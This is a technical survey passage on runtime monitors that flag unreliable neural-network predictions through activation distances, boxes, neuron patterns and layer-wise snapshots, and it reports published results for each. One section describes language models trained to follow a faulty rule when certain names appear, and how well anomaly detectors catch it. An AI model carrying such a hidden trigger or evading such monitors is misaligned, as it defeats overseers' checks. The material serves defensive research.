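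The network had 512 such directions. A simple classifier labelled 94.1% of images correctly using only the nine with the most variance, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% using the other 503. Those 503 were better than the top nine at detecting the house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.88, and were as good as the full distance. Ignoring the classes and measuring from a single overall mean also gave 0.94.

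So most of the signal comes from directions that contribute little to the classification. This explains how the distance can add to what softmax already provides, and Kamoi and Kobayashi did get better detection by combining the two kinds of score. But an unusual value in such a direction may show that an image is new without showing that the label is wrong.

### Counting neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the clouds altogether. They divide each activation vector by its length, giving z = a(x)/‖a(x)‖, and do the same for the stored training vectors. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector:

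r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The neighbours may belong to any class. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a stray training image. The researchers set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A short distance to the k-th neighbour means the training vectors are dense there, so this method also estimates density, but without assuming that the distribution has a particular shape.

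Dividing by the length was essential. Unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter vectors, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Without the division, the share of unfamiliar images that the supervisor accepted rose by 61 percentage points. However, the division also removes differences in length that could be informative. In the car and truck example, a vector at (14, 1) is 10 away from the nearest car, but only 0.17 away after the division, because the two point in almost the same direction.

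The methods' results differed greatly on ImageNet. The table shows averages over four collections of unfamiliar images. All the methods used the same conventionally trained network, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images. The energy score is computed from the sum of the exponentials of the raw class scores.

| Score | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
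| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 87% | 35.8 ms |
| Largest softmax output | 0.82 | 67% | 7.0 ms |
| Nearest neighbours, all training vectors | 0.84 | 55% | 10.3 ms |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of them | 0.85 | 54% | 7.0 ms |
| Energy score | 0.86 | 58% | 7.0 ms |

The Mahalanobis distance, which worked very well on small images, was barely better than chance. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes and the complexity of the data, which make the assumption of bell-shaped clouds less plausible. Nearest neighbours did much better but didn't clearly beat the energy score, which needs no stored vectors. The nearest-neighbour AUROC rose to 0.91 when the researchers trained the network to explicitly pull images of the same class together, and to 0.94 when they also limited unusually high activations. Both results depend on that training method, which a team can't apply if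 it receives a finished network.

### Comparing two classes

The scores so far mainly measure how unfamiliar an input is. The trust score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, is aimed at wrong predictions instead. It asks whether some other class would fit the input better:

trust(x) = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class)

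The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example. The method can first discard a chosen fraction of each class's examples, taking those in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers or mislabeled. A ratio below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one, which is a warning. The ratio is close to 1 for an input midway between two classes, an ambiguity that a plain distance can miss.

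The trust score resembles the distance-based form of surprise adequacy, but its numerator starts from the new input, while the denominator of surprise adequacy measures between two training inputs. The difference shows up far from the data. In the table, the network predicts "car" for all three vectors, and the training examples are the same two cars and two trucks as before:

| Activation vector | Distance-based surprise (high is suspicious) | Trust score (low is suspicious) |
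|---|---|---|
| (4, 1.5) | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| (4, 5) | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| (14, 1) | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The vector (14, 1) is far from both the cars and the trucks, so surprise adequacy ranks it as the most suspicious of the three. The trust score ranks it as safer than (4, 5) because it is closer to the cars than to the trucks.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means it probably disagrees. A high score does not guarantee a correct answer, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs. In experiments on five small tabular datasets, the trust score identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On image networks, the trust score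 gave little or no improvement, and the researchers call their CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

### Layer, dimensions, storage and speed

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of formula. In the digit network of Kim and colleagues, the likelihood form detected one type of adversarial image with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from any of three earlier layers. From the last hidden layer, its AUROC was 0.38, worse than chance, because it rated the altered digits as more familiar than the ordinary ones. The best layer also depends on what the supervisor has to detect. On CIFAR-10, the distance-based form's AUROC for the same attack type rose from 0.79 in the first layer to 0.95 in the last. For a simpler attack, it peaked at 0.83 in an early layer and fell to 0.70 in the last. Engineers can find the best layer only if they have examples of the inputs they want to detect.

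The covariance matrix for a layer of 2,048 neurons has about four million entries, and Sun and colleagues warn that inverting it can be numerically unstable. Most methods therefore reduce the number of dimensions in the vectors. Lee and colleagues average each neuron group's responses over the whole image. For large image collections, Jiang and colleagues keep only the 20 directions with the most variance and get similar performance. Kim and colleagues leave out neurons whose values hardly vary.

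Discarding low-variance directions looks risky, because Kamoi and Kobayashi found that those directions carried most of the signal about unfamiliar images. The trust score may still work without them because it compares known classes, which the high-variance directions separate well. Leaving out single neurons is probably less harmful than leaving out directions, each of which usually combines many neurons.

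The Mahalanobis detector stores only one mean per class and one matrix, while the other scores require storing individual training vectors. A million vectors of 2,048 numbers take up about eight gigabytes at four bytes per number, which is too much for many embedded computers. A simple search also has to compare each new input with every stored vector. A sample of the vectors is usually enough. On ImageNet, 1% of them worked as well as the full set when k was reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10.

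Weiss and colleagues studied how much computation surprise adequacy requires. They rewrote the original software to process many inputs at once and to run the network once per input instead of twice. The time to compute distance-based scores for 10,000 digits fell from 284 seconds to 13 on a laptop and from 132 seconds to 4 on a desktop. The time for likelihood-based scores fell from 10 seconds to 4 on the laptop and did not improve on the desktop. A supervisor that receives one camera frame at a time would get only part of this speedup, because it cannot process large batches.

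They also tried three ways of choosing a subset of the training vectors. One picked vectors at random, another kept the least surprising ones, and the third removed near-duplicates. When random sampling or near-duplicate removal reduced the vectors to a third of the original number, the distance-based form lost less than 1% of its ability to detect adversarial images. Random sampling, the simplest and fastest method, was slightly better than the others on realistically corrupted images.

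For the replication, Weiss and colleagues trained 100 digit-recognition networks that differed only in the random elements of training. The distance-based form averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on adversarial digits and 0.84 on corrupted ones, while the likelihood form averaged 0.92 and 0.78. This confirms the original finding, but only on digits. The test counted every altered image as a bad case, even if the network classified it correctly, so the figures are weak evidence of how well either form catches errors.

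Performance also varied between networks, which the averages don't show. On adversarial digits, the likelihood form ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across the 100 networks, while the distance-based form varied by only 0.02. A supervisor that performed well on one version of a network may therefore do worse after routine retraining, even if the network is just as accurate.

A supervisor can get more from a noisy score by looking at several inputs in a row. *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) combines the Mahalanobis distance with the cosine similarity to a random sample of training vectors. It then uses a statistical test to compare the scores of the most recent 25 to 50 inputs with scores from the training sample. This suits gradual changes, such as a hospital moving to new recording equipment, but the test could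 easily miss a single strange input. The combined distance score reached an AUROC of 0.77 on single recordings of brain activity, for a network that detects epileptic seizures.

### Language models with a planted fault

The same formulas apply to language models, whose layers also produce activation vectors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) wanted to detect when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, without knowing beforehand what that way would be. They trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others like "Bob". The tasks included arithmetic, judging a text's sentiment and answering questions about city populations.

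The supervisor learned what was normal only from easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested it on hard questions with names it had not seen. They used the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the vectors are around a given vector and around its neighbours. A vector just outside a tight cluster therefore stands out, while the same gap in a loose cluster would not.

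Averaged over the tasks, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, and the local outlier factor 0.85 and 0.76. The averages conceal a sharp split between tasks. These are the mean results over all the detectors that the researchers tried, including some that were not based on distance:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
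| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some detectors failed on Llama because the model had not properly learned the faulty behaviour on three other tasks, so there was little to detect. This does not explain the failures on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the behaviour. In the population data, the correct answer was always "true" in the easy Alice-like examples and never in the hard ones, so even normal test questions differed from what the supervisor had learned. Mistral's detectors worked despite the same flaw in the data.

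Changing the formula would probably not have helped. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Both tended to work only where the activations for the two kinds of prompt were well separated.

It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. When an earlier version of the data used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", detection was easier on most tasks, probably because the activations revealed the name. Even with the extra names, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.83) than on those where it gave a wrong one (0.79). If a supervisor should block only wrong answers, every alarm on a right answer is a false alarm. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, but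 do not consider them ready for high-stakes use.

### Skin lesions that looked too familiar

In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) audited distance scores on a network that classifies skin lesions into eight types. The network's labelled training images came from ISIC, a large archive. The scores did worse than chance at distinguishing held-out ISIC images from those in PAD-UFES, a collection of smartphone photographs.

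The network's designers had wanted it to ignore where an image came from, so they applied adversarial domain training to these two collections, which penalizes the network if its activations reveal the source. The audit covered 13 trained versions, across three strengths of an additional penalty meant to separate information about the lesion from information about its surroundings. Each version represented each image with 16 numbers.

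The Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.40, and nearest neighbours 0.41 to 0.42. A result below 0.5 means that the smartphone photographs usually scored as more familiar than new images from the archive. In the versions without the additional penalty, the median squared distance was 8.6 for the smartphone photographs and 13.5 for the archive images. Three scores that do not rely on distance, including the energy score, averaged no more than 0.45. Strengthening the penalty raised the ratio between the largest and smallest variance in the data from about 75 to more than 5,000, but the Mahalanobis result hardly changed.

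The 16 numbers still contained information about the source. When Tran trained simple classifiers to use them to tell the two collections apart, the classifiers reached 0.72 to 0.81. However, these classifiers had labelled examples from both collections, which a supervisor watching for unknown inputs does not have. The distance scores were based only on the archive images, and the other collection's differences did not place it farther from them.

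The cause of the reversal remains uncertain. Tran checked whether the smartphone photographs clustered around ordinary moles, the most common class. About 62% to 64% of them lay nearest to that class, compared with 53% of the archive images, but this was not enough to explain the result. Adversarial training is an obvious possible cause. The distance scores averaged 0.83 on a conventional network, but that network also had a different design and represented each image with 2,048 numbers. The audit included only one version of it.

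The audit measured whether the scores distinguished images by source, not whether they detected wrong diagnoses. Adversarial training was meant to make the two sources look alike, and accepting smartphone photographs is correct if the network classifies them well. If it classifies them badly, the supervisor is dangerous because it would accept them more readily than images from the archive. Tran advises testing a distance-based supervisor directly on images from the domain that the adversarial training targeted, since good results on other unfamiliar images may not carry over.

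## Drawing boundaries around recorded activations

A distance score rises gradually as an activation vector moves away from the training data, and engineers have to choose a threshold. Other supervisors take the boundary from the training data. They record the activations that the training images produced, store them as a region, and reject a prediction if the network's activations fall outside it. Many of these supervisors come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, and much of their appeal is that engineers can state exactly what an alarm means.

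### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce each activation vector to a pattern of ones and zeros, where a neuron is 1 if its value is above zero and 0 otherwise. After training, they run the training images through the network again and store the patterns of the correctly classified images by class. In operation, the supervisor rejects a prediction if the new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

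Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the correctly classified cars in the training set produced only the patterns 1100 and 1110. A new image produces the activation vector (1.8, 0.3, 0, 0.2), and the network labels it "car". Its pattern, 1101, is not one of the two recorded for cars, so the supervisor rejects the label. This may well be a false alarm, because the pattern differs from 1100 only in the fourth neuron, whose activation is barely above zero.

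To avoid such alarms, the supervisor can also accept patterns close to the stored ones. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. Allowing a distance of 1 admits 1101 and five other new patterns, so the region now holds eight of the 16 possible patterns. Allowing a distance of 2 admits all but 0001 and 0011, which makes the supervisor nearly useless. A distance of 2 is much less permissive in a layer of 40 neurons, where only 821 of about a trillion possible patterns lie within that distance of any given one.

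The supervisor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes/no questions about one neuron at a time. For 1100 and 1110, the questions are whether neuron 1 is on, whether neuron 2 is on and whether neuron 4 is off. The diagram skips neuron 3 because either value is acceptable. A lookup takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. But the diagram can become very large, and the practical limit is around 200 neurons. For bigger layers, the supervisor monitors only the neurons whose values most affect the score of the predicted class.

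They tested the method on a digit-reading network that got 1.19% of its validation images wrong, using a layer of 40 neurons. The paper reports the two middle columns of this table, and the last column follows from them and the error rate:

| Hamming distance allowed | Images rejected | Alarms that were true | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
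| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

Enlarging the region makes each alarm more likely to indicate a real error, but the supervisor then misses most errors. At a distance of 2, it accepts 99.4% of ordinary images but misses five errors in six.

A network for German traffic signs gave a better result, with a supervisor that covered only the stop sign and monitored a quarter of a layer's 84 neurons. Increasing the distance from 0 to 3 cut false alarms from 29.6% of the images to 2.1%, while true alarms fell only from 3.3% to 2.5%. The evidence is weak because the published percentages fit a sample of 240 images, which would mean eight true alarms before the change and six after.

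### From patterns to boxes

A pattern ignores how strongly each neuron responds. The vectors (1.8, 0.3, 0, 0) and (180, 30, 0, 0) both give the pattern 1100, though the second may be far beyond anything in the training data. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead record each neuron's smallest and largest values over the training images. These limits form a box in the space of activation vectors, and the supervisor rejects a prediction if any neuron is outside its limits. Storing the box takes two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of training images.

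*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons. Five training vectors of one class are (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The box around them runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. A new vector at (0.7, 0.8) is inside the box, although it is far from all five.

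The remedy is to sort the vectors into clusters and give each cluster its own box. The first three vectors get a box from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.5 to 1.0, and the last two get one from 0.6 to 1.0 and from 0.2 to 0.3. The vector (0.7, 0.8) is outside both, so the supervisor now rejects it. The two small boxes together cover one-eighth of the large box's area. Henzinger and colleagues keep adding clusters until another no longer makes the groups much tighter, and a parameter sets how much improvement is enough.

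In a test of the boxes, networks trained on some of the classes in a dataset were shown images from all of them. An image from a withheld class can only get a wrong label, so a good supervisor should reject it. The supervisor was also expected to catch wrong labels on the known classes. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and sets of images of digits, clothing and traffic signs. A threshold on the largest softmax output did poorly when the network had been trained on few classes.

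The boxes were also faster to check than on/off patterns. Checking 10,000 digit images took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with patterns in one layer. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the patterns, but this excludes the clustering, which took almost 160 seconds. For a layer of 84 neurons, the pattern method ran out of memory on an eight-gigabyte laptop.

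Wu and colleagues add boxes around the vectors of misclassified training images. If a new vector falls only in a box from correct predictions, the supervisor accepts the label. If it falls in boxes of both kinds, the verdict is "uncertain". Otherwise, the supervisor rejects the label. Many uncertain verdicts mean that the boxes are too large or that the network does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

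One experiment tested 480 supervisors that draw boxes around a digit network's recorded activations, varying the digit, the layer and the clustering. The test set was 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. False alarms were generally rare and misses common, because the boxes were still too large. Finer clustering caught more of the clothing, but at the extreme each training vector gets its own box and any new vector falls outside.

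### What an alarm guarantees

A box never rejects an image that was used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that if a box has "converged", meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge it, an alarm guarantees that the input does not belong to the predicted class. No finite dataset can show that a box has converged, so they imitated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes. This necessarily removed the false alarms, and it often hardly changed how many unfamiliar images the supervisor caught.

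Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, describes a small laboratory vehicle course where the recorded region was far from converging, and slight changes in daylight pushed activations outside it. He considers a false alarm rate of around 1% too high for autonomous driving, so his method allows for small disturbances when building the region. For each training image, it lets each value at a chosen layer, or each pixel, vary by up to Δ and calculates bounds on what the later layers could produce.

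Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b and turns negative results into zero. A training image gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, so the neuron's value is 0.7. If Δ is 0.1, a can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.2 to 0.4. The smallest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the box must include that whole range. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds that are sometimes wider than necessary but never too narrow. With on/off patterns, a neuron counts as "either" if its range includes both on and off.

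The guarantee is as follows. Let h(x) be the list of values that input x produces at the layer where the disturbance enters. If the supervisor raises an alarm for x, then for every training input t there is at least one position j with

|h_j(x) − h_j(t)| > Δ.

If some training input is within Δ of x in every value, x cannot cause an alarm.

This guarantee is precise but weak. Almost any two camera frames differ noticeably in at least one pixel, and a supervisor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only alarms. An accepted input may be far from all the training data, because the boxes contain empty space, and the network's answer may be wrong even if the input is close. Cheng's construction includes every training input without checking whether the network handles it correctly, so the supervisor will accept a training image that the network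 gets wrong, and a near copy with the same mistake.

In the laboratory, where the network planned the vehicle's path from camera images, the robust version cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten frames a second, that would be one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same, but gives no rates. Some supervisors with no false alarms also gave few warnings.

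The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes another use for a box, which distance scores don't offer as readily. Proving that a whole network never produces an unsafe output is usually infeasible because there are too many possible images. Engineers can instead try to prove that the last few layers produce no unsafe output from any vector inside the box. The proof holds only while the activations stay in the box, which the supervisor checks. Someone must also define "unsafe output" in advance. The method can rule out an output such as "turn sharply left", but not a wrong label, because whether a label is wrong depends on what is in front of the camera.

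### Bell curves for single neurons

A box has to contain every recorded activation, so one odd training image stretches it permanently. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues instead fit a bell curve to each neuron's values, and report better results than with boxes. According to the tutorial, the supervisor accepts a value between μ − κσ and μ + κσ, where μ is the neuron's mean, σ is its standard deviation and κ is a number the engineers choose. It rejects the prediction only if more than a set number of neurons are out of range.

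This tolerance matters because even ordinary images push some neurons out of range. With κ = 3, a neuron whose activations follow a bell curve is out of range for about 0.3% of ordinary images. If 100 such neurons varied independently, about a quarter of ordinary images would put at least one of them out of range, but fewer than one in 200 would put three or more out of range. Real activations need not follow a bell curve. The tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality as a more careful basis. It holds for any distribution and allows up to 11% of values to be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

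Separate intervals also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, which both the Mahalanobis distance and clustered boxes can detect. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines the intervals with clustered boxes.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a later comparison that shares two authors with the Gaussian paper, is hard to interpret. It compares 19 supervisor scores on a digit network, leaving out the box method because that method has no single threshold to vary and so no AUROC. The Gaussian method gets an AUROC of 0.16 on handwritten Japanese characters and 0.00 on digits with inverted colours, which would mean that almost every inverted digit was scored as more normal than every ordinary one.

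More likely, some scores in the comparison have the wrong sign. The energy score and the largest raw class score usually rank images in almost the same order, yet their AUROCs add up to exactly 1 in all five of the paper's main tests. Reversing the Gaussian score as well gives AUROCs of 0.84 on the Japanese characters and 1.00 on the inverted digits, but only 0.52 to 0.57 on images with added noise, higher contrast or rotation.

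### Tight boxes and many neurons

Each neuron adds a condition that an input must meet. Suppose a box encloses 1,000 training vectors, and a new image comes from the same distribution. For any one neuron, the new value is equally likely to take each rank among the 1,001 values, so it has a 2/1,001 (0.2%) chance of being the largest or smallest. If the neurons varied independently, a box over 40 of them would reject 8% of such images, and a box over 500 would reject 63%. Splitting the 1,000 vectors into ten clusters of 100 raises the chance per neuron to 2% and the rejection rate for 40 neurons to 55%.

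Neurons in a real layer vary together, which lowers these numbers, but small boxes over many neurons still need a lot of data. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per class of traffic sign, so they had to use coarser clusters and widen every box by 10%. On digits with five known classes, widening the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms, though larger boxes also let more errors through.

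The researchers tried "octagons", which, unlike boxes, limit how pairs of neurons vary together. Octagons fit the data more tightly, but the number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons. Boxes in four layers caught more errors than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

On/off patterns have the same difficulty. According to the tutorial, other researchers avoid the memory limit of decision diagrams by storing the patterns in a plain array and comparing them on a graphics processor. This makes larger layers practical, but 60,000 training images can still cover only a tiny fraction of a trillion patterns, so the supervisor depends heavily on the Hamming distance the engineers allow.

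### Measuring how far outside

A hard boundary treats a vector just outside a box the same as one far away. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses the boxes to compute a graded score instead. One version counts how many values are outside their limits, and the other adds up how far outside they are. Both use the best-fitting box of the predicted class. With the two small boxes above, (0.21, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.8) each have one value out of range, but the total excess is 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The count is more informative with hundreds of values.

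In image networks, a group of neurons often applies the same filter at every position in the image. Yahiaoui and colleagues summarize each group by its smallest value, its largest value and the share of positions where it is active. Clustering works badly in very high dimensions, so they form clusters using only the share of active positions. They then build the boxes from all three numbers and the layer before the output.

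The score is also weighted over all classes by the softmax outputs, in case the predicted class is wrong. The table gives AUROC figures for the counting version. "Far" images look very different from the training data, while "near" images show new classes that resemble the known ones. SCALE is a recent method that rescales activations within the network.

| Score | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
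|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Boxes, predicted class only | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Boxes, weighted over classes | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| SCALE | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The boxes are clearly better than the older distance scores on far images. On near images from CIFAR-100, they do worse than plain softmax unless the weighting includes softmax. Using more layers widens the gap between far and near results. Adding three earlier layers in each block to the layer before the output raised the far figure on CIFAR-100 from 0.83 to 0.90 and lowered the near figure from 0.80 to 0.77. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which new but similar classes share with the old ones.

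Boxes did best on near images when the network was a transformer, a newer type. For two transformers trained on ImageNet, the weighted count scored 0.82 and 0.83, while the best of the other methods scored 0.80 and 0.79. In all these tests, the bad cases were unfamiliar images, not wrong predictions.

### Object detectors and language models

An object detector draws a labelled rectangle around each object it finds in an image. These rectangles are also called "bounding boxes", but they are unrelated to limits on neurons. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka expected their patterns to extend to YOLO, a detector that divides the image into a grid whose cells each propose objects. They also tried the patterns on a network that picks out the car ahead on a motorway, but gave no numerical results for it.

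*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) extended a supervisor for classifiers to networks that locate several objects. *BAM* (2024) applies boxes to the same task. Unlike earlier methods, which required a modified network and a more complicated training objective, it works with a detector that has already been trained.

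The tutorial lists four ways a detector can fail: it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give it the wrong label or get its size wrong. A supervisor that checks detections one at a time could catch the last three, but not a missed object, because there is no detection to check.

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) extends the box method to language models that engineers have adapted to a subject with LoRA, a technique that trains small additional layers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The supervisor clusters the activations that the training questions produce in these layers and puts a box around each cluster. It then widens the boxes, in proportion to how much each value varies, until they accept 95% of a separate set of questions on the subject. If a question's activations fall outside every box, the supervisor treats it as off-topic. Rewording a question can move its activations,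 so the method includes an extra step to keep paraphrases inside the boxes.

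## Dissector: checking prediction snapshots across layers

Dissector uses a layer's activations to determine which class the network would predict if it stopped at that layer, whereas distance scores and boxes compare the activations with recorded ones. When a twenty-layer network labels a photograph "car", the activations at the tenth layer often already contain some evidence for "car". If the tenth layer still favors "truck" and only the last few layers change the prediction, the network may not be able to classify the image reliably.

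Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) offer *DISSECTOR* as an alternative to retraining and redeploying a network whenever it meets unexpected conditions. They divide inputs into "within-inputs", which the network can handle, and "beyond-inputs", which it can't, a distinction close to the idea of model scope. They assume that the network's confidence increases across its layers when it processes a within-input, while a beyond-input probably produces confused intermediate predictions.

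### From layers to a validity score

Engineers start with a trained classifier and choose some of its intermediate layers. They attach a small classifier, called a sub-model, to each chosen layer and train it to predict the class from that layer's activation vector. This training doesn't change the original network. For each new image, every sub-model turns its layer's activations into a list of class probabilities, called a prediction snapshot.

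Dissector then compares the snapshots with the network's final answer, since the true answer is unknown. A snapshot strongly supports the final class if it gives that class far more probability than the strongest rival. If a rival is ahead, the snapshot counts against the final class. Dissector scores every snapshot this way and averages the scores into one validity score for the image. Later snapshots get more weight because the network has processed the image further by then. The weights can grow linearly, logarithmically or exponentially with depth. A prediction with a high validity score looks trustworthy, and the supervisor rejects predictions that score below the threshold.

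Suppose a network labels two images "car". One shows a hatchback and the other a camper van. Three invented snapshots give these probabilities for car, truck and bus:

| Image | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Camper van | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 |

A simple way to measure support is to subtract the strongest rival's probability from that of "car". This margin is a simplification for the example and not Dissector's own formula. For the hatchback, the margins are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.83. For the camper van they are −0.30, −0.05 and 0.20, because "truck" leads in the first two snapshots. The weights in the next table are also only illustrative:

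| Weights | Hatchback | Camper van |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Logarithmic (1, 1.58, 2) | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Linear (1, 2, 3) | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Exponential (1, 2, 4) | 0.60 | 0.06 |

With any of these weightings, a threshold of 0.2 accepts the hatchback and rejects the camper van. Steeper weights raise both scores because uncertain early snapshots count for less. If the weights are too steep, though, the score depends almost entirely on the last snapshot, which comes from a layer close to the network's output, and the earlier layers add almost nothing.

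### What the experiments found

In experiments on image classifiers, Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.8935 and a maximum of 0.9894, with an added running time of 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* that this time covers only the calculation of the validity scores and excludes the time the sub-models take to produce snapshots for every new input.

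On adversarial images the average AUROC was 0.9983, nearly perfect. This is probably because a slight alteration hardly affects the early layers and its effect grows large enough to change the label only in later ones. The early snapshots would then still predict the original class, unlike the final one. An attacker who knows about the snapshots could try to change them too, so this result does not guarantee that the supervisor would withstand a determined attack on it.

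Wang and colleagues also report that Dissector raised a network's accuracy in use by up to 16% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on ImageNet. Gains of this kind come from withholding doubtful predictions, and their value depends on how many the supervisor withholds. A rerun by Xiao and colleagues, who built the rival tool SelfChecker, makes the cost visible. They tested Dissector on ten combinations of network and image collection. The table shows six of them, and its last two columns follow from the published rates:

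| Images and network | Network accuracy | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | All images rejected | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ConvNet | 99.4% | 61% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Clothing, ResNet-20 | 92.7% | 55% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.2% | 54% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.5% | 61% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 69.5% | 75% | 21.6% | 37.9% | 87.8% |
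| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 66.8% | 83% | 23.8% | 43.4% | 89.9% |

On CIFAR-100, Dissector raised accuracy among the accepted images by 18 to 23 percentage points but rejected about four images in ten. On CIFAR-10 with the VGG-16 network, it rejected only one image in twelve and halved the error rate among the accepted images. Averaged over all ten combinations, Dissector caught 60% of the errors, and the other 40% would have reached the rest of the system.

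Dissector caught some errors that the network made with high confidence. Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and report that 63% of its errors had a largest softmax output above 0.8. Dissector caught 54% of all the errors. Only 37% had a largest softmax output of 0.8 or less, so at least 17% of all the errors were both confident and caught.

### Right answers with wavering layers

The assumption of rising confidence is plausible for a typical image, but it can fail even when the network's final label is correct. For example, the edges and colours that early layers detect may not be enough to distinguish a cat from a small dog. If only the layers near the end can separate the two, the snapshots resemble those of the camper van, and the supervisor may raise a false alarm. Giving the early snapshots less weight reduces this problem.

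Giving later layers exponentially more weight doesn't help when a late layer points to the wrong class. Xiao and colleagues show a digit network with three convolutional layers that correctly reads a handwritten 3. They inferred a class for each layer by checking which digit's training activations were most similar, and got 3, 3 and 2. This is SelfChecker's method rather than a trained snapshot, but a snapshot could also be wrong at the third layer. If the margins for the final class were 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2, equal weights would give a validity score of 0.27 and the exponential weights 0.10, making a false alarm more likely.

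The same network read a handwritten 6 as a 1, and its three layers pointed to 1, 6 and 6. In earlier research cited by Xiao and colleagues, Kaya and colleagues call this "overthinking", when a network reaches the correct answer at an intermediate layer and then abandons it. Although confidence in the correct answer did not simply grow or fail to grow here, Dissector should still do well on such an error because it compares the snapshots with the final class, and two of the three layers pointed to a different class.

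### Wrong answers with no disagreement

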